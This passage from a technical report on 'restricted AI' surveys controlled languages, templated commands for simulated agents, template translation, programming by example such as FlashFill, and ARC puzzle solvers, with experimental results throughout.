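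Attempto's parser can help by showing the user a paraphrase of how it interpreted each sentence. For the bracket, the paraphrase might be "There is a bracket that is corrosion-resistant", which should make the mistake easier to spot. A paraphrase can't reveal a missing requirement, though, because the parser only has the sentences the user entered.

Some systems avoid free typing altogether. In Drafter, for example, a user starts with an incomplete sentence such as "Schedule this event by applying this method" and chooses a replacement for each vague part. The user doesn't have to remember the grammar, but can choose only from what the designers have provided, as with the menus in NLMENU.

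Professional writers find controlled languages difficult too. Vermeulen, in *How to Implement Simplified Technical English and Write Clearer Documentation*, says the standard is hard to learn by self-study and that many writers complain about how long it takes. Caterpillar, the machinery company, had an earlier controlled language of about 800 to 1,000 words, but dropped it in 1982, partly because it couldn't get its writers to follow the guidelines. A program that rejects forbidden sentences would enforce the rules, but writers who hadn't learned them couldn't get anything done.

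### The pump bracket in Attempto

The earlier request was to "design a light bracket that holds the pump and is easy to remove." An engineer might restate it in Attempto-style sentences like these after making several decisions the request left open.

| Sentence | What the engineer had to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Pump-7 is a pump. | Which pump the request is about |
| Every acceptable bracket carries at least 24 kg. | The pump's mass (12 kg, say) and a safety factor of 2 |
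| Every acceptable bracket contains at most 600 g of aluminium. | What counts as light, and which material to use |
| Every acceptable bracket has at most 2 bolts. | What makes a bracket easy to remove |
| If an acceptable bracket has a bolt then the bolt is a wing-bolt. | Whether the user will have a spanner |

The request has grown from 13 words to 43 and is much more precise. The designers of a restricted AI would also have to give the words an engineering meaning. They could connect "carries" to a program that calculates loads, as LUNAR's programmers connected "contain" to a procedure that checked a table. None of this requires information about what people think.

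But the sentences still allow some terrible brackets. A five-kilogram steel bracket contains no aluminium, so it meets the limit of 600 grams. A bracket welded to the wall has no bolts, so it meets both requirements about bolts, but it is almost impossible to remove. A human designer wouldn't propose either of these, because the purpose is obvious from the original request. The restated version leaves out that purpose and keeps only the engineer's guesses about how to achieve it.

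The engineer can fix these mistakes by limiting the total mass and requiring the bracket to come off without cutting, but has to notice each one first. Also, no sentence connects Pump-7 to the bracket. A human reader might easily miss this omission because people assume the bracket is for the pump.

The sentences also give only the conditions that every acceptable bracket must meet, so they don't imply that a bracket meeting all of them is acceptable. To get a design, the engineer has to add a rule that any such bracket is acceptable, or the system's designers have to build one in. Either way, someone is claiming that the list of conditions is complete, which people are bad at judging.

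Some of the original request is very hard to restate. "Light" expressed a preference for less mass, and the engineer would probably have accepted 650 grams for a much better fastening. A 600-gram limit rules that out. Attempto can express comparisons, but someone would still have to decide how many grams a quicker removal is worth.

The engineer could also write "Every acceptable bracket is easy-to-remove" if the dictionary contained the adjective, and the parser would produce a correct formula. But unless somebody had defined the word, the system could not test whether a design satisfied the formula. An inspector would read the sentence as an instruction and might wrongly assume that the system was checking designs against it.

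The verb "design" is also a problem. Attempto has commands, such as "John, identify a car!", but its rules don't specify what it takes to carry one out. The system's developers would have to define designing in advance, including when the system should stop searching and what it should deliver. This is reasonable for a system that only designs brackets, but it would take much more work for one that receives a different kind of task every day.

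### Controlled languages for prompting language models

Developers who write long prompts for language models have some of the same problems as people who write specifications. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controlled language for writing prompts, called CNL-P. A CNL-P prompt has labelled sections for the model's role, the constraints on its answers, the types of data it will handle, and the steps it should carry out.

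The fixed structure lets an ordinary program check a prompt for errors before anyone uses it. Suppose a prompt limits a user's region to the US, Canada, Australia, the UK or India, but a later step uses Japan. Xing and colleagues built a checking tool that finds this error, while GPT-4o repeatedly missed it. The tool was right in all 47 test cases, and GPT-4o in 76.6% of them. The comparison favours the tool, because Xing and colleagues derived the test cases from the kinds of error that the language's rules define.

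Another experiment tested whether language models can follow CNL-P without an explanation of it. Five models each did six classification tasks, with 50 questions per task, using prompts in CNL-P, ordinary English and two simpler templates. The models were about as accurate with CNL-P as with ordinary English. The format doesn't seem to confuse them, but these results give little reason to think it makes them more accurate.

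Xing and colleagues rate their language, CNL-P, on Kuhn's scales at 3 for precision, 5 for expressiveness, 4 for naturalness and 4 for simplicity. This combination would be remarkable, since among Kuhn's 100 languages, none with the top rating for expressiveness is rated above 1 for simplicity. The explanation is that much of a CNL-P prompt is free text. The grammar specifies where a description goes but allows almost any words inside it. A few pages may be enough to describe the labels, but nobody could describe exactly everything that the free text might contain.

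The models can follow CNL-P because their developers trained them on vast amounts of human text and code. Every CNL-P prompt must also assign the model a role, such as a medical expert, which the model can play only if it has learned something about how such a person writes. The same kind of knowledge made answers from "Professor Smith" more truthful in Andreas's example.

CNL-P therefore does little to keep human knowledge out of an AI system, though it was not designed to. A restricted AI could use its data type checks. If the prompt declares that a material must be steel or aluminium and that a mass must be a number, a simple program can reject "oak" and "fairly light" in those fields. But an engineer could still type "design a light bracket that is easy to remove" as a step, and the checking tool would accept it.

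## Templated commands in simulated worlds

A templated language is much narrower than a controlled language such as Attempto. Its designers write a few sentence patterns with slots, such as "Put the [object] on the [place]", and list the words that can fill each slot, which together determine every possible command. Attempto's users can add words and write sentences its designers never thought of.

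Researchers often use these languages to train agents, programs that observe and act in a simulated world. A computer can generate millions of commands and check whether the agent carried out each one. Like Attempto's parser, the agent needs no training on human text.

### Learning words from rewards

Winograd had to write down what "pick up" and "block" meant in SHRDLU. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, had an agent learn such meanings for itself. The agent received a written instruction, such as "ladder", and earned a reward if it carried it out. The vocabulary included 40 nouns for shapes, from "apple" to "zebra", and 13 colours.

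At first, "ladder" is an arbitrary label to the agent. It wanders and sometimes reaches the ladder by accident. The learning algorithm then makes the successful actions more likely when the agent receives the same word with a similar view. The ladder appears in different places and beside different objects, so the agent can earn rewards reliably only by approaching ladder-shaped things after the word "ladder".

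An agent trained on rewards alone learned nothing. A reward is one number after a long series of actions, so it gives very little information about which action helped. The agent succeeded when Hermann and colleagues also trained it to make predictions, for example about what it would see next and which words matched what it was seeing. It could then follow some instructions that contained new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. This is useful because 40 shapes and 13 colours make 520 combinations.

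The resulting agent understands very little about what its words mean. It can find a chair, but it wouldn't learn from its training that people sit on chairs or get annoyed when somebody takes theirs.

### How 31 words make a very large language

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built a world of small rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors. Commands include "open the door on your left" and "put a ball next to the blue door". The language has only 31 words, but its grammar allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ commands.

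1. A description has an article ("a" or "the"), one of six colours or none, one of four nouns, and one of four locations or none. This makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions, of which 70 are of doors and 210 are of things the agent can carry.
2. The agent can go to any of the 280, pick up any of the 210, open any of the 70, or put any of the 210 next to any of the 280. This makes 280 + 210 + 70 + (210 × 280) = 59,360 clauses.
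3. A clause can stand alone or join another with "and", which makes 59,360 + 59,360², or about 3.5 billion combinations.
4. Each of these can also stand alone or join another with "then" or "after you". Two connectors and two lots of 3.5 billion make about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ commands.

One command can therefore carry up to 64 bits of information, nearly twice the 33 bits needed to single out one living person, so a short word list doesn't guarantee that commands reveal little about the people who write them. Limiting the language to balls, boxes, keys and doors helps more. A user could deliberately encode a secret message in a series of colours, but ordinary users would reveal very little.

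The commands also omit steps that the agent may have to take, such as unlocking a green door with a green key or moving a box that is in the way. The agent can learn these steps from how doors and boxes behave, much as SHRDLU worked out that it had to move the pyramid.

### The cost of learning from demonstrations

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained most of their agents by imitation. They wrote a program, called the bot, that could carry out any command, and the agent learned to predict the bot's next action from the command and its view of the room. For comparison, they trained other agents by reward. The table shows how much training the agents needed to succeed 99% of the time in a single room.

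| Task | Demonstrations from the bot | Attempts when learning by reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the red ball | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to a named object | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |

The hardest level used the full language in a maze of nine rooms, and the agent succeeded only 77% of the time after a million demonstrations. Some methods reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Giving the agent demonstrations of tasks it had just failed, for example, cut the number by a factor of about 1.5 to 4. But Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically replace the bot as teacher. Methods have improved since 2018, so these figures mainly show how much a person would have had to teach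 an agent that started with no language.

The bot itself needed no training, because it received each command already broken down into its parts and its programmers had coded in how keys and doors work. If the designers of a restricted AI can write such a program for their domain, they may not need a trained agent. Learning is more useful when nobody can write the procedure, such as when a robot has to recognise a chair from a camera image.

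### New combinations of familiar words

A hand-written interpreter can usually handle new combinations of words, but a trained agent may not be able to. If the interpreter has one test for "red" and another for "square", it can find a red square the first time somebody asks for one.

*A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test called gSCAN. An agent on a grid receives a command such as "walk to the red small circle cautiously" and must produce the right sequence of steps and turns. "Cautiously" means looking both ways before each step. After training on more than 300,000 demonstrations, the agent faces commands or situations that differ from its training in one systematic way. The results are for an ordinary neural network of the time.

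| What was new in the test | Correct sequences (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing systematic | 97.7 |
| Pushing a heavy object that the agent had only pulled before | 92.5 |
| "Small circle" for a circle that had only ever been "the circle" or "the large circle" | 35.0 |
| A red square | 23.5 |
| A familiar adverb with a different verb | 22.7 |
| An adverb the agent had met in only 50 examples | 4.6 |
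| A longer sequence of actions than any in training | 2.1 |
| A target to the south-west | 0.0 |

The score for red squares varied a lot between training runs, but most of the other scores were consistently poor. The agent was nearly perfect on commands like those in its training but failed at walking south-west. This removes much of the benefit of giving a restricted AI a short grammar, because an inspector could list the commands the system accepts without knowing which ones it would carry out correctly.

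Better networks solved much of this problem. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, performed strongly on most of the tests once it could relate the words directly to the objects on the grid. Many of the remaining errors seemed to reflect a general difficulty with combining words, regardless of what was on the grid. They also found that the models still needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

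gSCAN's design includes a small piece of human knowledge. Whenever a command mentions a "small square", the program that generates the grid adds a larger square. Ruis and colleagues did this because people normally mention size only when it helps distinguish between things, in line with Grice's maxims. An agent could learn from this that "small" implies a bigger one nearby, which is a harmless fact about how people talk, without seeing any human text.

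### What happens when people use their own words

Users rarely keep to templates unless forced to. Hill and colleagues measured what happens when users depart from them, in one of the most direct experiments on how much an agent gains from pretraining on human text. The experiment dates from 2020, so its language model was tiny by current standards.

In each trial, a simulated room contained three movable objects, a bed and a tray. The agent trained for about 30 million trials on templated commands such as "Put a train on the bed", which used only 19 different words. The researchers then showed people a room containing one red object and one white one, and asked them to type an instruction for putting the red object on the white one. The instruction was not supposed to mention colours or other properties. People wrote things like "Move the train toy onto the bed" and "Keep the cup in atub".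 Their instructions contained 180 different words, some misspelled.

The researchers compared several ways for the agent to turn words into numbers. The simplest gives each whole word its own code, so unfamiliar words, including misspelled ones, get codes the agent never learned to use. Another method splits words into common fragments, so part of a misspelled word may still be familiar. The researchers also trained some agents with typing noise, which replaces each letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard 1% of the time. Other agents used BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, which gives similar codes to words that people use in similar ways. BERT also brings in some of the social knowledge contained in that text.

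| Agent | Templates | Synonyms for both nouns | People's own instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places a random object in a random place | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Whole words | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Whole words, typing noise | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Word fragments | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Word fragments, typing noise | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| BERT, simplest version | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| BERT, extra layer linking words to images | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
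| BERT, extra layer, typing noise | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| People | – | – | 0.69 |

On people's own instructions, success rose from 0.36 with whole words to 0.70 with the best use of BERT. Word fragments and typing noise account for 0.20 of that gain, without any pretraining on text. The list of fragments did come from BERT, but a list of common letter sequences contains hardly any information about people. BERT and the extra layer account for the other 0.14. The table has no agent with the extra layer but without BERT, so part of that 0.14 might come from the layer rather than from pretraining.

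The results followed a similar pattern in a second task, where the agent had to find one of two objects, with 80 possible names. On the names that people used, the agent with whole-word input scored 0.61. Typing noise raised this to 0.70, and the best agent with BERT reached 0.76.

The results for synonyms are very different. When the researchers replaced both nouns, so that "Put a train on the bed" became "Put a locomotive on the bunk", the agent with whole words succeeded only 3% of the time, which is worse than chance. Fragments and typing noise raised this only to 13%, while BERT and typing noise reached 70%. An agent could not have learned from the templates, the room or the spelling that a locomotive is a train, so the information had to come from somewhere else.

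Agents without pretraining did better on people's own instructions than on synonyms, probably because people often used the same words as the templates. Most people call a mug a "mug", for example. Every task was to put one object on top of another, so an agent that could pick out "mug" and "bed" could ignore the rest of the sentence. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could understand new wordings of the same 20 tasks, not new kinds of task.

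The comparison with people is also less impressive than it looks, because the human score came from only five testers who were new to the game. They failed partly because some instructions were hopeless, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when everything in the room could be a toy, and because a toy car looked much like a bus. Hill and colleagues conclude that the best agent must have been close to perfect whenever it had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

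A designer could get much of BERT's benefit here by going through 180 words by hand and writing a dictionary in which "locomotive" means "train" and "bunk" means "bed". LIFER already supported adding synonyms in the 1970s. The dictionary would contain almost nothing about people beyond what they call things and the human purposes already built into words like "bed" and "tray". But this works only because the room contains so little. Nobody could write such a dictionary for everything an engineer might say about a building.

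### Translating each request into the nearest template

Designers can use a language model to translate free-form requests into templates instead of putting the model inside the agent. Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020) tried this with BabyAI in *Unnatural Language Processing*. They collected about 5,000 instructions by showing people videos of an agent carrying out commands and asking them to write instructions that would make a robot do the same.

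Their method represents every sentence as a vector, a list of numbers, by averaging the codes that BERT gives to its words. It then finds the template command whose vector is closest to that of the user's sentence. If *x* is the user's sentence and *T* is the set of template commands, the translation is

π(*x*) = the *t* in *T* that minimises 1 − cos(embed(*x*), embed(*t*)).

Here embed(*x*) is the sentence's vector, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The agent then does whatever it would have done if the user had typed the template:

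*f*(*x*) = *g*(π(*x*)),

where *g* is the agent trained on templates and *f* is the complete system. For example, if a request has a cosine of 0.9 with "put the blue box next to the door" and 0.8 with "go to the blue box", the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the system chooses the first.

The experiment used about 40,000 commands, so the program didn't compare the request with all of them. It first chose a pattern, such as "put the [item] next to the [item]", and then filled the slots. A single vector for the whole sentence was poor at distinguishing a yellow door and a red ball from a red door and a yellow ball. The researchers therefore added a second score that compared the sentences phrase by phrase.

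| System | Success on people's instructions |
| --- | --- |
| Agent trained on templates only | 0.56 |
| The same, with BERT inside the agent | 0.54 |
| Agent trained on templates, then on 2,048 human examples | 0.59 |
| Translation, whole sentences only | 0.59 |
| Translation, with phrases compared too | 0.63 |

Translation did slightly better than training on 2,048 human examples, but it raised the success rate only modestly, from 0.56 to 0.63. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had reported 97.9% success for a similar agent given template commands on the same level. If this agent could do roughly as well with template commands, translation recovered only about a sixth of the success the agent lost when people used their own words. The method helped more with database questions, raising average accuracy from 0.19 to 0.37.

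Adding BERT to the agent made it perform slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the few words in the templates. Overfitting may also have occurred in the putting task, where two versions of BERT without typing noise scored below 0.56, the score of an agent with no pretraining. Knowledge from human text seems to help an agent only if training doesn't tie the agent to the exact wording of the templates.

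For restricted AI, BERT's place in the system matters more than the few points it gained. All the knowledge from human text is in the translation step, and the agent never receives the user's sentence. It receives one of about 40,000 commands, so a request can give it at most about 15 bits of information. If an engineer mentions that her director hates delays, no template covers the remark, so it never reaches the agent. The user could also check the chosen template before the agent acts on it, as TQA's users could check its queries.

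The formula is risky because it always picks the nearest template, even when none is close to the request. One person in the experiment wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door", where the original command was "put a yellow box next to a gray door". BabyAI has no word for a door at the top of the screen, so the translator has to drop "top" or replace it, and it can't recover "gray" because it uses no information about the room. A designer could have it reject a request when even the nearest template is too far away. That would help with wildly unsuitable requests, but losing one important word may hardly change the distance.

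### Translation in household tasks

In *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021) tried a similar approach with longer household tasks, such as putting two vases on a cabinet. They trained a translator on human instructions paired with short commands such as "Put Apple Table". The translator needed only instructions for household tasks, not general text.

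The translator was very accurate, with an F1 score of 97.1%, but it made little difference to the agent's performance. In familiar rooms, the agent completed 35.2% of tasks with translated commands, 33.8% with the original human instructions, and 32.3% with BERT. The best version, at 37.6%, put the part of the translator that processed human wording inside the agent, but this exposes the agent to the user's wording again. In unfamiliar rooms, every version completed less than 4% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore had little to do with wording.

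The short commands also left out which object was meant and gave only its type, so "another vase" became simply a vase. Pashevich and colleagues give an example in which the instructions send the agent back to "where you were standing previously". A command that names only a type of object cannot refer to that place.

### Robots that may ignore the instruction

Many newer robot systems are vision-language-action models. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and human text, then train it to produce a robot's movements. Such models should easily handle the word "locomotive", and researchers have tested them by changing the instructions.

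*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applied seven kinds of changes to a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording of instructions did much less damage, but further tests suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instructions completely, not because they understood them well. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) also found that models behaved the same way when the instruction was corrupted or even meaningless. These results are about a year old and concern one family of tasks, so newer models may follow instructions more closely.

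An agent can ignore its instructions and still succeed if the scene alone reveals the task. BabyAI's easiest level has this weakness by design, because the room contains only one object and the agent's task is to go to it.

An earlier experiment may have had the same problem. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) trained a simulated robot arm on instructions that people had written freely in English, then tested it on about 15,000 instructions with unfamiliar synonyms. An agent that used a pretrained language model succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 37.6% for one that learned language from scratch. This supports the finding that pretraining helps with synonyms.

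But they also tested both agents on instructions in 16 other languages, which shared no vocabulary with the training instructions. The agent without pretraining should have understood nothing, yet it succeeded 27.9% of the time, while random movements never succeeded. It had presumably learned which tasks were likely given the state of the table. If so, many of its successes with English synonyms may also have depended little on the words.

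A better test keeps the scene the same and changes the command. The putting task did this well, because an agent that ignored the words would have to guess among three objects and two places and would be right only a sixth of the time. Templates make such tests easy to generate, since a program can pair any room with any command and check the result. With 20 commands, an inspector could try them all in thousands of rooms. This is an advantage for a restricted AI, although nobody could do the same with all of BabyAI's language.

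### Requests that no template fits

Templates make it easy to swap one listed object for another, but hard to ask for a new kind of goal. In the method used by Hill and colleagues, designers must write a test to check for each spatial relation between objects. There is a test for "on", but if a user wants the cup under the bed, someone has to write another, and the agent then needs more training. BabyAI's checking program is likewise limited to goals that its programmers have defined.

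BabyAI's commands also can't express exceptions directly. The language has "and", "then" and "after", but no "not", "unless" or "except", so a user can't write "open every door except the red one". The user could name the other doors one by one, but a command can have at most four clauses. Designers could add "except" fairly easily, but they would then have to decide what it covers, and whether the agent may open the red door if that is the only way to reach another door.

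Users also can't refer to anything outside the word list. People often identify things by their history, their position or somebody's plans for them, as in "the top door" or "the one you moved earlier". A template for the pump bracket might be "Design a [material] bracket for [pump] with at most [number] [fastener]". An engineer could fill that in quickly and would reveal little about herself. But she couldn't ask for a bracket like the one in the boiler room that is shallow enough for the door to open. If she complained, the designers could add a slot for depth, but she would have to measure the gap herself because the system would still have no word for the door.

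## Specifying tasks by example

People who can't describe a task in words can sometimes show what they want. In programming by example, the user gives a few inputs with the desired outputs, and the system looks for a rule that fits them all. This seems to suit a restricted AI because the user doesn't have to describe the task in any language. But many rules usually fit the same few examples, so the system needs a way to choose between them.

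### How FlashFill finds a rule

The best-known system of this kind is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind it. Gulwani had studied online forums where spreadsheet users asked experts for small programs, and found that the users mostly explained what they wanted with examples. Getting the right program often took several rounds of messages over several days.

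FlashFill searches for programs in a small language for handling text. A program can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces, repeat a step, or treat different kinds of input differently. It specifies where a copied part starts and ends by counting characters or by describing the surroundings, such as "just after the first space".

Suppose a user has a column of names and birth years, and types "Berg" next to "Anna Berg 1984". Many rules would give this result, including these:

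- Always write "Berg".
- Copy the second word.
- Copy the last word before the number.
- Copy everything between the first word and the number.
- Copy everything from the sixth character onwards, except the last five characters.

FlashFill keeps every program that fits by dividing the output into all its possible pieces and storing the ways of producing each piece, because listing the programs one by one would take far too long. "Berg" has ten pieces, from single letters to the whole word. If FlashFill found 20 ways to produce each piece, it would store 200 entries, and joining the pieces in every possible way would give 185,220 programs. For "de la Cruz", 1,100 entries would represent about 16 trillion programs.

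The user now types "de la Cruz" next to "Juan de la Cruz 1990". FlashFill finds the programs that fit this row and keeps those that also fit the first. This eliminates the programs that return the fixed text "Berg", the second word ("de") or the last word before the number ("Cruz"). The program that returns everything between the first word and the number still fits. So does the one that counts characters, because "Anna" and "Juan" both have four letters.

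Both of these rules return "Ann Lee" for "Mary Ann Lee 1975", but the user wanted only the surname, "Lee". If the user corrects this row, FlashFill's language can still express a rule that fits all three examples: start after the last capitalised word that is followed by another word, and stop before the number.

That rule also fails on Ana Lopez Garcia, who has two surnames, as is usual in Spain, because it returns only "Garcia". Her name has the same pattern of capitals and spaces as "Mary Ann Lee", so the pattern can't show that "Ann" is a given name and "Lopez" is a surname. The user can tell them apart by knowing something about names. *Transforming Spreadsheet Data Types Using Examples* acknowledges that cleaning up names, dates and units requires some background knowledge about the data.

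### Choosing between the rules that fit

FlashFill ranks the remaining programs and uses the one at the top. It ranks a program higher for joining fewer pieces, for using broad categories such as "letters" instead of narrow ones such as "capital letters", and for describing a position by its surroundings instead of counting characters. In the example, "everything between the first word and the number" therefore ranks above the rule that starts at the sixth character, which would turn "Bob Smith 1962" into "mith".

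Gulwani justifies the ranking by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is usually right, but admits that some of the choices are "subjective" and that the evidence for them is that they have worked well. So the ranking is partly a record of what spreadsheet users tend to want. It contains very little information about those users, though Gulwani also suggests adding more by personalising the ranking with each user's recent tasks.

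*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system similar to FlashFill that avoided fixed text where it could. This preference usually works, but it can produce strange results. Given "Mr Feynman" as the output for "Richard Feynman", the system took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard", so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". People wouldn't make this mistake because they know that "Mr" is a title. Later researchers dealt with such failures by adding handcrafted features to the ranking, each of which added a little more human knowledge.

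FlashFill can also prompt the user to check a result. It runs all the remaining programs on every row and highlights any row where their outputs differ. After the first two examples, it should highlight "Mary Ann Lee 1975", because some of the remaining programs return "Ann Lee" and others return "Lee". Detecting this difference requires no knowledge of names. But FlashFill should also highlight "Bob Smith 1962", which no human assistant would need to ask about.

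Gulwani tested the method on more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team. One round was typically enough if the user started with an example of each input format, and no problem took more than four rounds or ten examples. FlashFill could also catch some typing errors, and when one user misspelled "Kimberly" in an example, it identified that row as the likely mistake. It couldn't do tasks that its language couldn't express, such as finding the day of the week for a date.

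### How people choose their examples

People don't usually pick examples at random when they want to convey a rule. A user who wants to extract surnames might choose "Juan de la Cruz" because it is an awkward case. A system that infers why the user chose this example can learn more from it. Pu and colleagues built such a system by applying the three layers of the rational speech acts model to examples instead of words.

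They illustrate the idea with a row of four cells, in which the user wants to fill an unbroken run. The user shows that the second cell is filled, then that the third is. Four runs fit these examples. A literal system gives each a probability of 25%, while the pragmatic system assigns different probabilities.

| Run of filled cells | Literal system | Pragmatic system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second and third | 25% | 31% |
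| First to third | 25% | 28% |
| Second to fourth | 25% | 21% |
| All four | 25% | 19% |

The run of two cells is now the most likely. Someone who wanted to fill all four cells would probably have shown that one of the end cells was filled, since this rules out more of the alternatives. (The two runs of three cells get different probabilities because the system also considers the order of the examples.)

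In the main experiment, 48 people used both a literal and a pragmatic system, which they knew as the white robot and the blue robot. They had to get each robot to recreate patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a seven-by-seven grid, with pebbles in the empty cells. Participants placed one symbol at a time, and after each one the robot guessed the whole pattern from 17,976 possibilities.

People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot (roughly five per pattern instead of eight), and 77% found it easier to use. They also chose examples differently. With the literal robot, they often had to place pebbles around a pattern to show where it ended, but the pragmatic robot could infer the size if they marked opposite corners.

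Pu and colleagues trained the pragmatic robot without human data. Its only model of people is the assumption that they choose examples that help identify the pattern. This is a thin speaker model, like the one for "blue" and "square". The assumption is wrong when, for example, a spreadsheet user fills in the first two rows just because they are at the top of the screen.

A simple ranking may also provide much of the benefit. Pu and colleagues wrote one that preferred patterns with fewer animals, then fewer kinds of animal. They tested it against the pragmatic robot with a simulated user that chose examples in the way the pragmatic robot was designed for. The ranking needed 3.8 examples on average and the pragmatic robot needed 3.34. This test favoured the pragmatic robot, so the difference might be smaller with real people. The pragmatic method also requires listing every possible program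 and example, which is feasible for 18,000 patterns but not for a language as large as FlashFill's.

### The same puzzles in words

Researchers can use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, to compare specifying a task by example with describing it in language. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

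*Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) turned these puzzles into a communication game. One person studied the examples and wrote instructions. Another person, the builder, had to draw the answer using the instructions and a new grid, without seeing the examples. The researchers called the resulting collection LARC.

For 354 of the 400 puzzles (88%), at least one description enabled a builder to draw the right answer, but on average builders were right only about half the time. Writers misunderstanding the puzzles doesn't explain this, because the researchers discarded any description that its own writer couldn't use to solve the puzzle. However, a writer who has seen the examples can easily fill in whatever the description leaves out.

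Acquaviva and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which most people easily solved over 80% of a selection of the puzzles from examples. Examples therefore seem to convey these rules better than a typical written description, although the two studies used different people and different selections of puzzles.

The successful descriptions contained much more than instructions. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases and found that three kinds were about equally common: steps to carry out, remarks about which ideas were relevant, and ways for the builder to check the result, such as how many red shapes there should be. The checks suggest that the writers expected builders to misread some steps. Many instruction-following systems turn each sentence into a command, so they cannot use the remarks or the checks.

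The researchers then gave 183 puzzles to a program that searched for solutions in a hand-built language of 103 operations, using a pretrained language model to interpret the descriptions. It solved at most one puzzle with descriptions alone, 18 with examples alone, and 22 at best with both. The examples were so useful because the program could run each candidate solution on them and discard it if the output was wrong. Language models have improved greatly since 2021, but examples still have this advantage. If an engineer's command comes with two worked examples, a system can check its interpretation of the command against them.

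### Solving the puzzles without training on text

Some recent systems solve ARC puzzles without having learned from any human writing. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes the most extreme of these, CompressARC, which is designed to learn only from the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it trains a new network with 76,000 parameters, which takes about 20 minutes.

The network turns random numbers into a complete set of grids for the puzzle, including the missing answer. Training tries to minimise this quantity:

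L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, *I*)) + cross-entropy.

The first term measures how far the network's input has moved from pure noise, which is roughly how much information the system has to store about the puzzle. The second measures errors in reproducing the grids the puzzle already shows. Neither depends on what the missing grid should be. Liao and Gu rely on Occam's razor, as Gulwani did. They expect the missing grid in the shortest description of the puzzle to follow the same rule as the others, because a different rule would take more information to store.

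In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. Liao and Gu could identify what the trained network had stored: the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table linking colours to directions. Designers of a restricted AI would like to be able to inspect it this way, though few engineering problems would produce such a tidy result.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about seven million parameters. The model keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the draft, then repeats the process. It learned from ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles, and from 160 similar puzzles in another collection. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by changing the colours and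 rotating, reflecting or moving the grids.

The next table compares these systems with models trained on large amounts of text. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of puzzles, and ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set from 2025. The scores for CompressARC on ARC-AGI-2 and for Claude Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on the puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives the scores for xAI's Grok-4.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
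| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC (2025) | The puzzle it is solving | 20% | About 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | ARC and similar puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI o3 (2024) | Text and other data | 87.5% | – |
| Grok-4 (2025) | Text and other data | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Text and other data | – | 37.6% |

These figures don't all come from the same test puzzles. When ARC Prize retested the Tiny Recursive Model, it got slightly lower scores of 40% and 6.2%. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version that stayed within the contest's limits on computing power. The 37.6% was the best verified score for a commercial model when ARC Prize (2025) published its results at the end of that year, and newer models are much more capable.

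The gap between the small systems and the best text-trained models is therefore large. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from text, because the commercial models are also vastly bigger and their developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes several successors to the small systems. So far, the small systems show that a system can learn some fairly abstract rules from examples without any human writing.

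### The human habits in the puzzles

Even without text, the puzzles reflect human thinking because people made them. Many rules fit two or three examples, but the correct answer is the one that follows from the rule the puzzle's creator had in mind. To score well, a system has to prefer the rules that people find natural.

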